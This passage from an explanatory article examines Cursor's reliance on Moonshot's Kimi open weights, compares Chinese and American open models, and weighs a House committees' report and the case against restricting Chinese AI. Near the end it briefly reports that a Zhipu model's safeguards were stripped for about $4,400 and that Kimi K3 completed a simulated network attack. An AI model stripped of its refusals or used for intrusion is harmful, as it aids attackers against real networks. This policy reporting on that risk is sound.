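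The retirement made little difference to Cursor, because Composer 2 and 2.5 are its own modified copies. Customers who only rent a model are more exposed. A Cloudflare customer who ignored the notice would have been using a different model at a higher price from 30 May. In this respect, open weights protect a company better than any closed model does.

Open weights don't protect Cursor against a halt in new releases. A 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Developers could also stop releasing open weights for financial reasons. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, considers it uncertain whether the ways Chinese developers make money from open weights will last. Moonshot's licence for K3 already places more requirements on large hosts than its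 licence for K2.5 did.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage through "structural dependencies". Open weights do create this leverage, but it would take effect slowly. Cutting off gas exports causes a shortage within days, whereas if Chinese releases stopped, companies would keep every model already released and only gradually fall behind competitors with newer bases. Hosts replaced K2.5 after four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how fast a general-purpose model becomes outdated, although Composer 2.5 was still on sale more than ten months after its base came out.

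Switching to another base also takes time. According to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026), the American food delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost at once. Cursor would have to repeat its own training on the new base. It launched Composer 2 within two months of K2.5's release, so the delay would probably be a matter of months if a good enough base existed elsewhere.

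### American open-weight models

Tunguz argued in March that it didn't. He put the average age of leading American open models at eight months and that of Chinese ones at seven weeks, and called eight months "three generations of models". He didn't list the models behind the averages, but the main American options fit his description fairly well. OpenAI's gpt-oss dated from August 2025 and Meta's last major Llama release, Llama 4, from April 2025. Meta had since turned to closed models. Nvidia was more active and had released Nemotron 3 Nano in December, but that model had only about 30 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2.5.

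CAISI's results allow a better test than release dates, because it ran gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, the Kimi model just before K2.5, on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9 | 84.3 |

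The Kimi model also led on the three other benchmarks, which put it ahead on seven of eight. The gap of nearly 14 points in programming matters most for Cursor. These scores are for finished models, and Cursor expected to retrain the agent behaviour itself. But it also wanted a base with a lot of knowledge, and Kimi led on the knowledge tests too. Tunguz was therefore right that gpt-oss was older and weaker.

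Tunguz expected an American response, citing Nvidia's commitment of $26 billion over five years to open-source AI. But by late 2026 American open-weight models had not caught up with Chinese ones. In July CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June. In November the House committees found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The committees have an interest in this finding because they want public support for American open models, but it is consistent with CAISI's measurements.

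The age gap may have mattered less by then than in March. Baseten retired Nvidia's Nemotron Super on the same day as K2.5, which suggests that American open models were also being replaced quickly. But a company that wanted the strongest open base would still have chosen a Chinese one.

### The House committees' report

The two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Cursor's maker, Anysphere. The letter to Anysphere focused on Composer 2 and the distillation allegations against Moonshot, according to the House Select Committee on China. The committees added DoorDash in July. Over seven months, they collected documents and internal evaluation records from the companies and held classified briefings and closed meetings with agencies, researchers and industry. They also examined whether American policy leaves companies any choice besides expensive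 closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release of 20 November.

The first of the report's five findings is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. The others are that:

- low prices, easy customization and near-frontier performance drive adoption;
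- much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models;
- Beijing deliberately uses open weights to increase dependence on Chinese technology, and its developers have begun to charge for them;
- the risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported 25 Chinese model families in "non-trivial" use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken a law.

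The committees wrote that the origin of Composer 2 became public only because an outside developer identified it. They also reported that Anysphere intends to consider dropping Chinese open-weight models over "geopolitical risk". Constantin points out that this plan is exploratory, with no decision or timetable. Still, the stated reason suggests that geopolitical risk was Anysphere's main worry. Running the model on American servers or training it further cannot remove that risk, because a law based on a model's origin would apply however safely the model ran.

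The chairmen compare Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Like that equipment, models can be hard to track, because a company can rename and adapt one until customers no longer know where it came from, as the launch of Composer 2 showed. But models are easier to remove. DoorDash could switch most of its models almost immediately, without the work of sending someone up a tower to replace a radio. Moonshot also has no connection to a copy of Kimi on someone else's server, whereas Huawei equipment sat inside networks and needed updates from its maker.

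The committees make twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, which would have a narrow waiver for the federal uses. They also call for systematic testing of Chinese models, an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the components in an AI product). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" if left to themselves.

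A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work could hurt Cursor even if its ordinary customers could still use Composer. A contractor writing software for a federal agency might have to stop using Composer 2.5, depending on whether the rule counted it as a Chinese model. Cursor did most of the computing used to train the model, but all of its parameters started as Moonshot's. A requirement to publish a bill of materials would have made Cursor name Kimi K2.5 at launch, which would have prevented most of the March controversy with almost no effort.

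The recommendations have no legal force, and the restrictions adopted by autumn were narrower. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) says a pending bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend the ban to all models from foreign adversaries. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

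### The case against restrictions

By July, the Trump administration was under pressure from several sides over Chinese models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Lobbyists wanted Washington to treat open models as a security threat, while nearly 200 American startups wanted to keep their access to the Chinese ones. Delangue's comparison of weights to steel supports a position similar to the startups', since it implies that safety rules should apply to the finished product.

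The main argument against a ban is that it would concentrate power in the few companies that can pretrain a strong model. Because American open models are behind, a startup without Chinese weights would have to rent a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may also be its competitors. Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf, and OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor in November. A supplier that can end a customer's access has some of the leverage that CNAS fears Beijing could have, and can use it faster.

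Opponents of a ban can also point out that it would restrict companies like Cursor, while the committees' most alarming examples concern attackers. The committees report that someone removed most of the safeguards from Zhipu AI's newest model for an estimated $4,400, which cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), although that network had no active defenders. Criminals can download these weights whether or not Cursor may use them. The examples are a reason to worry about publishing powerful weights at all, which is a separate question from whether an American company should build on them.

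There is a good case for restricting Chinese models in federal systems and power grids, where a hidden flaw could do great damage and the government can afford an alternative. Extending the restrictions to all businesses is harder to justify. A company that uses Kimi to sort support tickets on an American server takes on much less risk, and forcing it to switch would mainly benefit the sellers of closed models.

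The strength of the concentration argument depends on how good American open models are. If they matched the Chinese ones, a ban would do startups little harm and wouldn't make them more dependent on closed developers. The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which many opponents of a ban would also welcome. Restrictions imposed before that alternative exists would leave startups without a comparable open model in the meantime.

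Cursor could handle such a gap more easily than most companies because its new owner pretrains its own models. That may be why Anysphere was able to tell Congress it would consider giving up Chinese weights. actAVA AI, whose healthcare model is a small addition to Kimi K2.6, would have to find a base model from another developer.
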